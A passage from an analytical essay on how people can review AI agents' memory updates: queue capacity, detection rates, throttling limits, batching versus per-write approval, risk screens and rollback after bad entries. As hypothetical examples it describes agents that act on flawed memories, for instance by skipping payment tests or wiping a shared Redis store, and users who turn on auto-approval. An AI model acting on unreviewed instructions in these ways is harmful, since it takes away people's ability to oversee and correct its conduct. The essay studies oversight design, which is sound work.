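An organisation could try to let the surplus wait. How long it waits depends on how close the arrivals come to capacity. In the simplest random queue, updates arrive at unpredictable moments, reading times vary at random, and one person takes the updates in order. If the reviewer can handle *μ* updates a day and *λ* arrive, the average time from proposal to decision is

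1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days,

which, as the course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, includes the time spent on the update itself as well as the wait. With a capacity of 20 a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of updates in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19.5 | 2 days | 39 |
| 80 | No stable average | Grows by 60 a day |

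Going from 18 to 19.5 arrivals a day adds only 8% to the work but makes the average delay four times as long. Some updates wait longer than the average, and at 19.5 arrivals about one in seven takes more than four days. Bursts lengthen the delays further, and agents probably write in bursts, since a single long session can produce a dozen notes. A cap should therefore be a little below what the reviewer can read, perhaps 18 updates a day for someone who can manage 20.

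At 80 arrivals a day, the queue holds 300 updates after five working days, and reading them would take another 15 days even if the agent wrote nothing more. Some of the evidence, such as the event files behind Codex's Computer History, would be gone by then. A queue only postpones the overload, so a throttle has to either reduce the number of updates the agent proposes or discard some of them.

Adding reviewers may not help for long either. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years if capacity otherwise stays level. Slowing the growth of the load helps more. Patent offices and journals find this difficult because anyone may submit, but a company can limit its own agent with a setting.

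### A worked limit

Suppose again that an agent proposes 80 updates a day and the reviewer has 60 minutes. Each update is one entry, and 5% of them, or four a day, are defective. The reviewer catches 70% of defects when spending three minutes on each entry and 30% when spending 45 seconds. These inputs are illustrative, though three minutes isn't long compared with the 17 person-minutes a page that Lucent's reviewers spent on specifications. The organisation can choose among three policies.

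| Policy | Time per entry read | Defects caught | Defects let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to 20 entries and read them all | 3 minutes | 0.7 of 1 | 0.3 |
| Read all 80 in a hurry | 45 seconds | 1.2 of 4 | 2.8 |
| Read 20 and admit the other 60 unread | 3 minutes | 0.7 of 4 | 3.3 |

The throttle reduces the number of bad entries by a factor of nine compared with rushing, mostly because it admits fewer entries of every kind. Cutting 80 entries to 20 would lower the number from 2.8 to 0.7 even if the reviewer still rushed, and careful reading lowers it further to 0.3. The agent also goes without 57 good entries a day.

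If the organisation insists on admitting all 80, hurried reading is better than careful reading of a quarter of them, 2.8 against 3.3. This contradicts the intuition behind Turan's model, but only because of the assumed 30%. If *x* is the share of defects a hurried reviewer catches, the two policies let through the same number when

4 × (1 − *x*) = 3.3, so *x* = 0.175.

The reviewer should read 20 entries carefully below 17.5% and read everything quickly above it. The threshold is a quarter of 70% because the hurried reviewer has a quarter of the time for each entry. Reading everything quickly is therefore better only if the first 45 seconds spent on an entry are worth more than an average 45 seconds of the full three minutes.

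### The shape of the detection curve

Engineers have studied this question for people who inspect products for visible faults. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, describes two basic ways of searching. An inspector who searches at random may look at the same spot twice, so the chance of having found a fault after time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*λt*),

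where *λ* now stands for how quickly the inspector finds faults. This curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, which favours a quick look at everything. A methodical inspector never looks at the same spot twice, so detection rises in a straight line until the whole item has been covered. A quarter of the time then finds a quarter of the faults, and the two policies tie.

Real searches can also have a slow start. Lee, Man and Chan (2019), in *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, had 28 engineering students use an on-screen magnifier to look for an X among 1,500 other letters. They fitted the times at which students found it to the equation

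ln(1 − *P*) = 0.29 − 0.0055*t*,

where *P* is the share of detections made within *t* seconds. The slope describes a random search, but the constant 0.29 delays its start. *P* doesn't rise above zero until *t* reaches 0.29 / 0.0055, or about 53 seconds. The exact delay is uncertain because it comes from a line fitted to the whole range of times. According to this curve, though, a student with only 45 seconds would have found nothing.

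A memory reviewer faces a similar delay when they have to find the right passage in an old session before they can check an entry. The curves in the next table all reach 70% detection at three minutes and differ only in shape.

| Assumed search | Detection at 45 seconds | Defects let through if the reviewer rushes all 80 | If the reviewer reads 20 and admits 60 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no delay | 26% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
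| Methodical | 17.5% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Random, after a 30-second delay | 11% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Random, after a 45-second delay | 0% | 4.0 | 3.3 |

With a random search, reading everything quickly is the better policy only if the delay is below about 19 seconds. Finding a remark in a transcript will often take longer than that. If the agent attached the passage to each entry, the delay might fall to a few seconds, and quick reading would become the better policy. Either policy would still let through far more defects than a limit of 20.

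These curves describe the search for one target on one image, but a memory entry is a claim that may need checking in several places. If an entry has lost a qualifier such as "today", the curve may stay at zero unless the reviewer opens the source session.

### What a sample of 20 can reveal

A team that reads 20 of 80 entries might also treat them as a random sample and admit the other 60 if the sample looks clean. The chance that 20 entries contain at least one defect is

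1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

The reviewer notices only 70% of defects, so each entry has a 3.5% chance of turning out to be a defect that the reviewer catches. The chance of finding at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)^20 = 0.51.

On about half of all days, the reviewer would find nothing and the team would admit the 60 unreviewed entries. If defects occur independently, those entries would still contain three defects on average, because the reviewer can't learn anything about one entry by checking another. A clean sample is slightly more reassuring if defects tend to cluster, for example because the agent misunderstood a whole session.

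Sampling works better as an alarm. If the agent started getting 20% of its entries wrong, perhaps after a change of model, the reviewer would find at least one defect in the same sample on 95% of days, and usually two or three. Sampling can also raise doubts about the reviewer. Someone who catches 70% of defects would find none in a five-day week about 3% of the time, compared with 22% for someone who catches 30%. A week without rejections is therefore a reason to test the reviewer with planted errors, though the agent may simply have made fewer errors that week.

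### When a limit is worth its cost

Counting only bad entries always favours a stricter limit, because an agent that writes nothing makes no bad entries. Setting a sensible limit also requires counting the good entries the agent loses. Inspection engineers have studied the same trade-off. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) derives the working speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. Kee reports that Drury and Chi tested such models on ten people inspecting circuit boards, with different fault rates and costs, and that the results supported the models.

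For memory entries, a simple version is

*W*(*A*) = *A* × [(1 − *p*)*v* − *p* × *h* × (1 − *d*(*T*/*A*))].

- *W*(*A*) is the net worth of a day's entries.
- *A* is the number of entries that go to the reviewer each day, with none admitted unread.
- *p* is the share of entries that are defective, which the formula in the first section called *q*.
- *v* is the benefit of one good entry.
- *h* is the harm done by one defective entry that gets through.
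- *T* is the reviewer's time per day, so *T*/*A* is the time per entry.
- *d*(*T*/*A*) is the detection probability at that speed.

The first term in the brackets is the expected benefit of an entry, and the second is the expected harm. If *v* is 1, *h* is the number of good entries needed to offset one bad one. With the inputs from the worked case, *W*(20) = 19 − 0.3*h* and *W*(80) = 76 − 2.8*h*.

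| Harm of a bad entry | Worth of 20 entries, read carefully | Worth of 80 entries, read in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 10 | 16 | 48 |
| *h* = 30 | 10 | −8 |

The two policies do equally well at *h* = 57 / 2.5 = 22.8, so a throttle is worthwhile when a bad entry does more than about 23 times as much harm as a good entry does good. Recording the wrong Redis port probably wastes about as much time as recording the right one saves, so throttling such notes would not be worthwhile. An entry that makes the agent skip payment tests for a month could easily do more harm than a few hundred correct port numbers do good.

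The break-even point depends heavily on *p*, the share of entries that are defective. With the same detection figures, it is 1.2 × (1 − *p*) / *p*. This is 10.8 if 10% of entries are defective and 119 if 1% are, so a company whose agent rarely makes mistakes has much less reason to slow it down.

No limit is strict enough for some entries, because even with three minutes of review each, the average entry does more harm than good once *h* exceeds 63. The organisation would then have to give each entry more review time, ban that kind of entry, or have people write it.

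The formula omits two things that favour the throttle. First, reviewers reject some good entries. If hurried reviewers rejected 26% of them, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did with correct assertions, the worth of 80 entries at *h* = 10 would fall from 48 to 28. Second, the formula gives the 80th entry of the day the same benefit as the first, although an agent presumably learns its most useful facts early, and a large store can itself make an agent perform worse.

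### Changing the minutes per entry

The calculations so far have used only two reviewing speeds. The random-search curve without a delay covers a whole range of speeds. It gives a detection rate of 26% at 45 seconds instead of 30%, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above. Fractions of an entry are averages over several days.

| Minutes per entry | Entries per day | Detection | Defects let through per day | Worth at *h* = 10 | Worth at *h* = 30 | Worth at *h* = 100 |
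|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80 | 26% | 3.0 | 46 | −13 | −220 |
| 2 | 30 | 55% | 0.67 | 22 | 8 | −39 |
| 3 | 20 | 70% | 0.30 | 16 | 10 | −11 |
| 4 | 15 | 80% | 0.15 | 13 | 10 | −1 |
| 6 | 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 96% | 0.02 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

At *h* = 30, any limit from 10 to 30 entries a day gives nearly the same result, so an organisation needn't find the perfect number. It does need a rough idea of the harm, because the best of these limits falls from 80 entries a day at *h* = 10 to seven or eight at *h* = 100. Setting the higher limit for the more harmful entries would do serious harm.

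The last rows are probably too optimistic. On this curve, detection approaches 100% as reading time increases, but developers who reviewed their own code at the recommended slow pace still missed nearly half of the defects. If detection of memory defects levels off at 70%, spending more than three minutes on each entry won't catch any more of them.

Nobody has measured the curve *d* for memory entries at any speed, or the defective share *p* for agents in ordinary use. The harm *h* is also unknown, because companies rarely trace incidents back to entries. The benefit *v* is slightly better known, but it varies widely between systems.

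People may also disagree about what counts as a defect. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but a company must decide whose judgement is the standard before it can measure *p* or *d*.

Even the reviewer's hour may not be fixed. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models scientific peer review, in which reviewers volunteer more time when they expect that time to establish more knowledge. As AI reduces the work of producing a paper, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, so the journal directs more scrutiny to weaker work. Each hour of reviewing then achieves less, and reviewers may offer fewer hours. An agent has no such motive to imitate anyone, but its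 good and bad entries look equally polished, and a reviewer who seldom finds anything worth rejecting may start to skip days. However, in figures Achim cites from a journal submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so the number of accepted invitations probably stayed about level. In that case, a fixed *T* is a fair assumption, even if the number of items keeps growing.

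### Spending review time by risk

An organisation doesn't have to choose the 20 entries at random. If software or a rule can sort entries into risk tiers, the reviewer can read the riskiest 20 carefully and let the other 60 through. When the 20 contain a share *s* of the day's four defects, the number that get through is

4 × (1 − 0.7 × *s*).

A random choice has *s* = 0.25 and lets 3.3 defects through, as before. The policy matches rushing all 80 at *s* = 0.43, so a screen is worth using if it puts more than 43% of the defects in the riskiest quarter, which seems achievable. If it puts 70% there, only 2.0 get through. The break-even harm, above which a limit of 20 is better, then rises from 22.8 to about 33, so a decent screen makes a strict limit less necessary.

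Those reviewed entries would also be 14% defective instead of 5%. Reviewers might then catch a larger share of the defects, since people tend to miss a smaller proportion when defects are more common.

It's unclear how well software can sort memory entries. The nearest figure comes from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests (2026)*, which describes a model trained on 33,707 pull requests written by agents. The model ranked pull requests using simple signs such as file types and the size of the change, and its top 20% contained 69% of the high-effort ones. But it predicted review effort, not defects. A memory entry such as "Skip the payment tests" is a tiny change that would cause no review work, so a screen based on size would probably put it in the wrong tier.

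*BatteryLake* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for data about ageing batteries. The system automatically accepts an AI's decisions when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The remaining error is calculated as the share accepted automatically times the error rate in that share, assuming reviewers are always right. If software accepts 60 of 80 memory entries and 2% of those are defective, this method gives 1.2 remaining defects. The other 2.8 are among the 20 entries that the reviewer reads. A reviewer who catches 70% of them misses 0.8, which brings the total back to 2.0, so the method leaves out two-fifths of the remaining defects.

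You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a lot from even a weak screen. A cheap check scores *K* records, and a careful check then examines the *B* records with the highest scores. *J* measures how much the cheap score reveals about which records are worth examining. The extra information gained, compared with examining records at random, grows at most in proportion to

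√(*J* × *K* × *B*).

A screen that is four times as informative could therefore double the extra gain without any more human time. The limit can be reached when the screen is weak, but the gains from screening more records soon level off unless a few records have exceptionally high scores. You's model also fits research better than memory, because in the model a scientific paper that nobody checks does no harm, whereas an unread memory entry may change what the agent does the next morning.

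A fixed alarm threshold can by itself overload the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the queue when most items are harmless. Suppose a group of agents proposes 1,000 entries a day, of which five are dangerous, and a screen flags all five along with 5% of the rest. The reviewer gets about 55 entries but, at three minutes each, can check only 20 in 60 minutes. Ranking the entries and sending the top 20 keeps the queue within capacity, but some dangerous entries may fall below the cut-off, so the organisation should hold the remaining flagged entries instead of admitting them.

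Reviewers should weigh the harm a mistake could cause as heavily as its likelihood. They should carefully read an entry that tells the agent to delete data even if 99% of such entries are correct, because at *h* = 1,000 the expected harm per entry is ten times the benefit of a correct one. They can leave a port number unread even if one in ten is wrong, provided the agent can find and fix the mistake within a minute.

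*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period, and slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. It suggests no numbers, but it lists what to track, including the time reviewers spend on each item and the share of planted errors they catch. Taking those two measurements at several speeds would give an organisation its own detection curve. Until it has one, it could start with a cap of 18 high-risk entries a day for each reviewer with an hour to spare, and have the agent stop saving such entries once the cap is reached.

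## Batches or a steady stream of updates

A reviewer with time for 18 entries a day could check each one as the agent writes it, or check them all at four o'clock. Choosing between a stream and a batch combines four decisions: when the agent proposes an update, when software groups the proposals, when a person reads them, and when they take effect.

The timelines below follow a single note, "Skip the payment tests", which an agent writes at 10:00 on a Monday.

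| Arrangement | Monday, 10:00 | Grouping | A person reads it | The agent can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save now, read optionally | Agent saves the note | None | Some other day, or never | From the next session |
| Pause for approval | Agent proposes the note and stops | None | Monday, 10:20 | Seconds after approval |
| Approve after each turn | Agent drafts the note and finishes its reply | By turn | Monday, 10:05 | Once the person approves |
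| Hold for a batch | Agent drafts the note and carries on | Friday | Friday, 16:00 | From Friday, if approved |
| Save now, review a consolidation | Agent saves the note | Friday, when a model rewrites the store | Friday, 16:00, in rewritten form | From the next session; the rewritten form from Friday |

In both of the last two arrangements, the review happens on Friday. The agent keeps running the payment tests all week if software holds its notes for a batch, but it may have been skipping them since Monday if the reviewer checks only the consolidation. Anthropic's dreams fall into the last row by default, because agents write to their stores as they work and only the reorganised copy has no effect until someone attaches it. If notes arrive evenly over a five-day week, the average note has been live for two and a half days before anyone reads it. A company that wants to review notes before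 they take effect has to hold back the original notes too.

### Approving every write

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* is a tutorial for building an agent that writes short programs to search a collection of documents and add to it. Searches run immediately, but when a program tries to save a document, the software records the proposed text and pauses the program for as long as the approver needs. After approval, the document becomes searchable within seconds, while a rejection ends the run without saving anything.

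Waiting for approval can also lead to conflicting updates. When the program resumes, the software reuses the recorded results of finished steps instead of repeating them. The tutorial's sample program searches for onboarding instructions and saves a new document only if it finds none. Suppose two runs search on Monday and find nothing, and someone approves both on Tuesday. Each would continue from its empty search result, and the collection could end up with two sets of instructions that disagree. Approving every write doesn't prevent such conflicts unless the software checks again at the moment of approval.

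Augment, which makes a coding agent, tries to let users review memories without stopping work. According to its article *How we built Memory Review* (2025), the agent used to save memories automatically, and users could audit them only by opening the raw file. Now a line such as "1 Pending Memory" appears in the summary after a turn, and the user can click it to approve, edit or discard the draft memory. Prompt review helps because a developer who said "skip the payment tests today" five minutes ago will probably notice if the draft omits "today". Augment gives no figures on how often users open or change these drafts.

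A reviewer also needs to see what a proposal would replace. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source format in which software shows the difference between a proposed write and the current store, and keeps the new text out of searches until someone approves it. The approval step can cover additions, deletions and merges. By default it doesn't cover the expiry of old entries, so a rule such as "never delete branches without asking" could expire without anyone's approval.

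The same software has an optional setting that starts approving a kind of update automatically after a number of consistent decisions. This reduces interruptions, but a run of approvals is weak evidence. If 5% of such updates are defective and the reviewer catches 70% of those, the chance of ten approvals in a row is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.7)^10 = 0.70.

Most kinds of update with that defect rate would therefore pass a ten-approval threshold at the first attempt.

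The MemoSync study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much work frequent approval involves. Participants using MemoSync averaged 25 control actions, such as approving or editing a memory, in sessions totalling about 131 minutes, or roughly one every five minutes. Those with automatic memory or a shared file averaged fewer than one. Even so, statistical tests ruled out more than a medium-sized difference in reported workload. When participants rated how closely the stored text matched what they wanted, the averages were 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the shared file. People who have just approved an entry may rate it generously, and paid volunteers in a two-hour study may be more patient than developers at work.

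Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some wanted fewer confirmations. One thought a stated preference for a naming style should go straight into memory. That seems reasonable for naming styles, but "skip the payment tests" is also an explicit instruction, and the software would have to detect that it applied only that day.

### Reviewing a consolidated store

An agent can consolidate its memory through small, separate changes instead of one large rewrite. MemoryPlugin's *Memory Suggestions* describes a model that reviews groups of similar memories and proposes individual deletions, updates, and merges of two to five near-duplicates. The suggestions wait in a queue and take effect only if the user accepts them. If another part of the app edits a memory in the meantime, the software cancels every suggestion that refers to it. It also records rejections so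 that the user doesn't have to reject the same idea again. Early versions deleted usage statistics and dropped phrases such as "since 2023" during merges, the same kind of damage as losing "today".

The table compares approval of every write with periodic review of a consolidated store.

| | Approve every write | Review a consolidated store |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Minutes if the reviewer is present; otherwise until someone answers | Days, unless the original notes are already live |
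| Interruption | One for each note or turn | One for each sitting |
| Fatigue | Many small decisions, with breaks between them | Can build up during a long sitting |
| Conflicts | Easy to miss unless software shows related entries | Easier to see, unless the model has already removed one side |
| Source | Usually the current session | Possibly dozens of sessions |
| Undoing a mistake | Remove one entry | Return to the old store, or reverse one change if the software kept a record |

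The biggest practical difference may be how easily a reviewer can trace a memory to its source. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from. With single writes, the reviewer can go straight to the right conversation. A dream runs in its own session, so the log for a merged entry would presumably lead to the dream rather than to the conversation behind the claim. The reviewer would then have to search the dream's transcript to find out which of up to 100 sessions the claim came from.

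### How many entries in one sitting

Turan's tiring reviewer, with a capacity *C* of 25, shows why the size of a sitting could matter. In a sitting of 100, the first 26 entries, each with no more than 25 before it, get full reliability. The next 39 add up to the equivalent of 23.4 perfectly checked entries, and the last 35, at the 20% minimum, add 7. The average is

(26 + 23.4 + 7) / 100 = 0.56.

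If the reviewer starts each of five 20-entry sittings rested, reliability never declines and averages 1.0. The rest between sittings is an added assumption, because the load never resets in Turan's model. If consolidation first reduces the 100 entries to 30 changes, reliability averages 0.99 in one sitting, with only the last four changes falling slightly below full reliability.

These large differences depend on the assumed curve. With the milder curve from the 1997 mammogram study, they are much smaller.

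| What the reviewer reads | Average detection, Turan's curve | Average detection, mammogram curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entries in one sitting | 56% | 72% |
| 20 entries in each of five rested sittings | 100% | 77% |
| 30 consolidated changes in one sitting | 99% | 76% |

Consolidating updates can also hide which session supports which claim. Suppose one session supports "Start Redis before the API tests" and another supports "Redis runs on port 6380", which is true only on one laptop. A model merges them into "Start Redis on port 6380 before the API tests." The instruction to start Redis first applies everywhere, but the port number applies only to that laptop. The reviewer can't tell which session supports which part, even if the entry lists both sessions. The software would have to link each claim to the passage that supports it.

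Some defects will therefore become impossible to find in the merged text. On Turan's curve, consolidation still beats one long sitting unless it hides more than 43% of the defects, but on the mammogram curve, hiding 6% cancels the benefit. Reviewing the 30 changes could also be as tiring as reviewing the original hundred if each change combines three or four old entries and the reviewer checks all their sources.

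Consolidating fewer sessions at a time should make the changes easier to check, because the reviewer has fewer places to look. Anthropic advises developers to start dreams with a small batch of sessions and add more once they are satisfied with the results, partly because costs rise with the number of sessions.

### What small batches save

Software teams have experience with limiting batch size, but little of that experience includes measurements of how well people review. Bloomberg uses a system called Pomona to send developers small improvements written by agents. *Pomona* (2026) analysed one team's changes over about three months, from mid-March to mid-June. The team then raised its size limit to 100 lines and began automatically rejecting anything larger. For five changes, Pomona added related subtasks to the team's to-do list to keep the change small enough to review. The new limit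 reflects one team's judgement after a trial, and the evaluation did not compare the defects that reviewers caught under different limits. *Pomona* also notes that lines are a poor measure of review effort, and that is even more true of memory entries.

Research on automated testing has firmer numbers on batching, though it addresses a different problem. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites earlier research on testing several code changes together instead of one by one. In 85% of projects, simple batches of two or four reduced the number of test runs by 44% to 50%. Larger batches make it harder to find which change caused a failure, and a risky change may have to wait for the rest of its batch.

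Batching saves runs because one successful run clears every change in the batch. It doesn't reduce a person's reading, since four memory entries read together are still four entries. The result does apply to admission tests. Suppose 5% of entries fail a test, and the software retests each entry in a batch whenever the batch fails. A batch of four needs an average of 1.7 runs instead of 4, a saving of 56%, while a batch of 20 needs 13.8 instead of 20, a saving of only 31%. Testing memory entries is a little more complicated than this, because a helpful entry can mask a harmful one in the same batch.

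Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pieces may give human reviewers too little context, and di Biase and colleagues found that splitting a mixed change did not clearly help reviewers catch more defects. It therefore makes sense to keep memory entries about the same service together, even in a small batch.

### What interruptions cost

*DeputyDev* (2025), about an AI code-review assistant, argues that every review has a fixed overhead, mostly from switching context. If each interruption takes three minutes of a reviewer's time and each entry takes three minutes to check, reviewing 20 entries takes 120 minutes when they arrive separately and 63 minutes when they arrive in one batch.

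| Schedule | Checking | Switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate approvals | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 4 sittings of 5 entries | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1 sitting of 20 entries | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 63 minutes |

Going from 20 interruptions to four saves 48 minutes, and going from four to one saves only nine more. The figure of three minutes per interruption is a guess, but a few small batches will provide most of the saving whatever the true figure is.

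The effort of reviewing also depends on who does it. A developer who is already reading the agent's reply can check a pending memory without changing tasks, and remembers the conversation. A colleague who gets the same request in the middle of other work has to switch tasks and open the transcript. Approving every write therefore suits the developer in the session much better than it suits a central reviewer.

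Too many requests can also make people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups.

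These reports cover failures, so they don't show how often approval prompts prevented damage or how many prompts people will tolerate. Agents also run commands far more often than they save notes. But a memory prompt that shows only "Skip the payment tests" has the same weakness as a prompt that shows only a command, and an agent that asks about every trivial fact could lead users to use the same switch.

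A limit on questions works better if the software saves the answers. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested agents that could ask a user only a few questions. In telephone-company tasks with the model GPT-6 Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line fell from 36% to 18% when the model could see more of the conversation, and was 1% when it kept a lasting record of what the user had said. The experiment measured the agents' behaviour, not the burden on people, but it supports keeping a record of rejected proposals in memory review, which the agent must check before asking again.

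### Undoing an update after it takes effect

An organisation that could completely reverse any bad entry might skip prior review and correct mistakes as they appear. Memory stores make it easy to undo the entry itself. Anthropic's hosted memory lets developers return to earlier versions. MemoryPlugin marks deleted memories instead of erasing them and records which entry replaced them. In Cloudflare's tutorial, a rollback deletes the document that the agent saved. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ChronoMem, which can restore a snapshot of the whole memory but does not reverse effects outside the memory.

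Restoring a whole snapshot discards the good entries written since it was taken. If an agent adds 20 entries a day and someone finds a bad one after ten working days, restoring the snapshot from before it was written would remove about 200 entries, of which perhaps 190 were fine. Reversing only the bad entry avoids that loss, provided the bad text hasn't been copied into other entries.

Neither kind of undo reverses what the agent has already done outside its memory. If a bad note led the agent to run FLUSHALL on a shared Redis server, restoring the memory store won't bring back the data. If a note led the agent to skip the payment tests for a month, deleting it makes the tests run again, but faulty code may already have charged customers the wrong amount.

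The bad entry may also have produced others. For example, on Tuesday the agent reads "Skip the payment tests" and writes in a project summary that the payment module has no required tests. On Friday, a reviewer deletes Monday's note, but the summary remains. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) simulated an extreme case in which nothing was ever removed from the store. After the starting errors, the agent wrote every further false record itself, in good faith, from what it had read, until the store was 99% false. Real stores get corrected and pruned, so that figure is not an estimate of the usual outcome, but the result is a reason not to leave unreviewed notes in use for long.

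Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested how well different repairs work after an agent has used a bad memory. They created 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, planted faults that changed the agent's final answer, and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. They then checked the repaired answer. If the repair had succeeded, they asked the last question again using the repaired store. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

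| Repair | Correct after repair, of 150 | Still correct when asked again | Good memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 51 | 29 | 79% | 4 |
| Erase the whole store | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4 |
| Trace what depended on the fault, redo selected steps | 128 | 94 | 100% | 6 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 10 |
| Trace dependencies, redo nearly every kind of step | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24 |

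Deleting the faulty memories was a poor repair because the error had already spread to the agent's later reasoning. Wang and colleagues' method, which traces dependencies and redoes selected steps, fixed the most answers immediately, but about a quarter of those failed again, so letting a language model judge the repair produced more lasting fixes. Redoing nearly everything worked best, but it took four times as many model calls as the selective method. It still left 33 of the 150 cases wrong, although the researchers had identified the faulty memories in advance and the agents had recorded which memories supported each step. An ordinary user would first have to notice the problem, and 10 of the 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed before building MemoSync typically checked memory only when results went wrong.

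Deciding which derived entries to remove is also difficult. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback should cover summaries, skills and profiles that came from the bad entry, but it can repair only the ones that somebody finds. Wang and colleagues' method kept a derived entry if it had at least one other trusted source, even if that source supported only part of it. Under this lenient rule, 141 of 143 derived entries could stay.

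Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, use the strictest possible rule. Their aim is privacy, so that when a user asks an agent to forget a message, everything written from it becomes unreadable. They count every message that the model could see while writing an entry as one of its sources. If an entry has *f* source messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

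(1 − *p*)^*f*.

With 1% of messages deleted, an entry with 130 sources has a 27% chance of surviving, and one with four sources has a 96% chance. The measured results were close to this. Deleting 1% removed 73.0% of the entries when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. These figures are upper limits on how far an error could have spread, because a model doesn't use all of its input.

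Window size also affects how much a reviewer has to check before an entry takes effect. An entry written from four messages can be checked against those four, while one written from a session summary may require checking more than a hundred. The smaller windows didn't make the memory less useful in this test. According to the survey of memory security, question-answering scores before any deletion were 31.8 with four-message windows and 27.8 with session summaries. The test used long personal conversations, so a rule that a coding agent learns over a whole session may need more context than four messages.

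Research on recovery is still young. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded after memory had gone bad or what resources it required. Wang and colleagues' results appeared two months later.

Undo is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior review when people will notice a mistake quickly and it does little lasting harm. This is usually true of a wrong port number, because the connection fails at once, but not of a skipped test, because everything appears to work.

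### Choosing an arrangement

Approving every write makes sense when the person who gave the instruction is still in the session, proposals are few, and a mistake could be serious. If someone else reviews, or the entries are mostly minor facts, holding the writes for review in batches saves the reviewer a lot of switching between tasks. A batch should be held for less time than the software keeps the source of its entries. A weekly batch would be too slow for memories from Codex's Computer History, whose event files last only 48 hours.

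Periodic consolidation is most useful when a memory store has filled up with duplicates and contradictions. The reviewer needs the old store, a list of individual changes and a link from each claim to its source. Without those links, it is safer for the reviewer to read the original entries in several shorter sittings, even though this takes longer.

Most organisations would probably do best with a mixture of batches and a steady stream. Suppose an agent proposes 20 updates on a typical day, 17 low-risk facts and three changes to standing rules, and the reviewer has an hour to check them.

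- The three rules go to the user one at a time, at the end of the turn that produced them, and have no effect until the user approves them. Five minutes each leaves time to ask whether "skip the payment tests" means only today.
- Software checks the 17 facts against the code where it can, groups them by subject and holds them for one sitting a day. At two minutes each, they take 34 minutes.
- The remaining 11 minutes a day add up to 55 minutes a week for checking the whole store.

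The weekly check is necessary because rules approved one at a time can still make an agent worse in combination. One developer in the MemoSync trial had a memory file of more than 2,000 lines and found it almost impossible to review in full, so reading from the top for 55 minutes wouldn't be enough. Software should run a fixed set of tasks with the memory on and off, and list possible conflicts, old entries and entries whose source no longer exists. The reviewer can then spend the time on that list, starting with instructions to skip, delete or stop asking.
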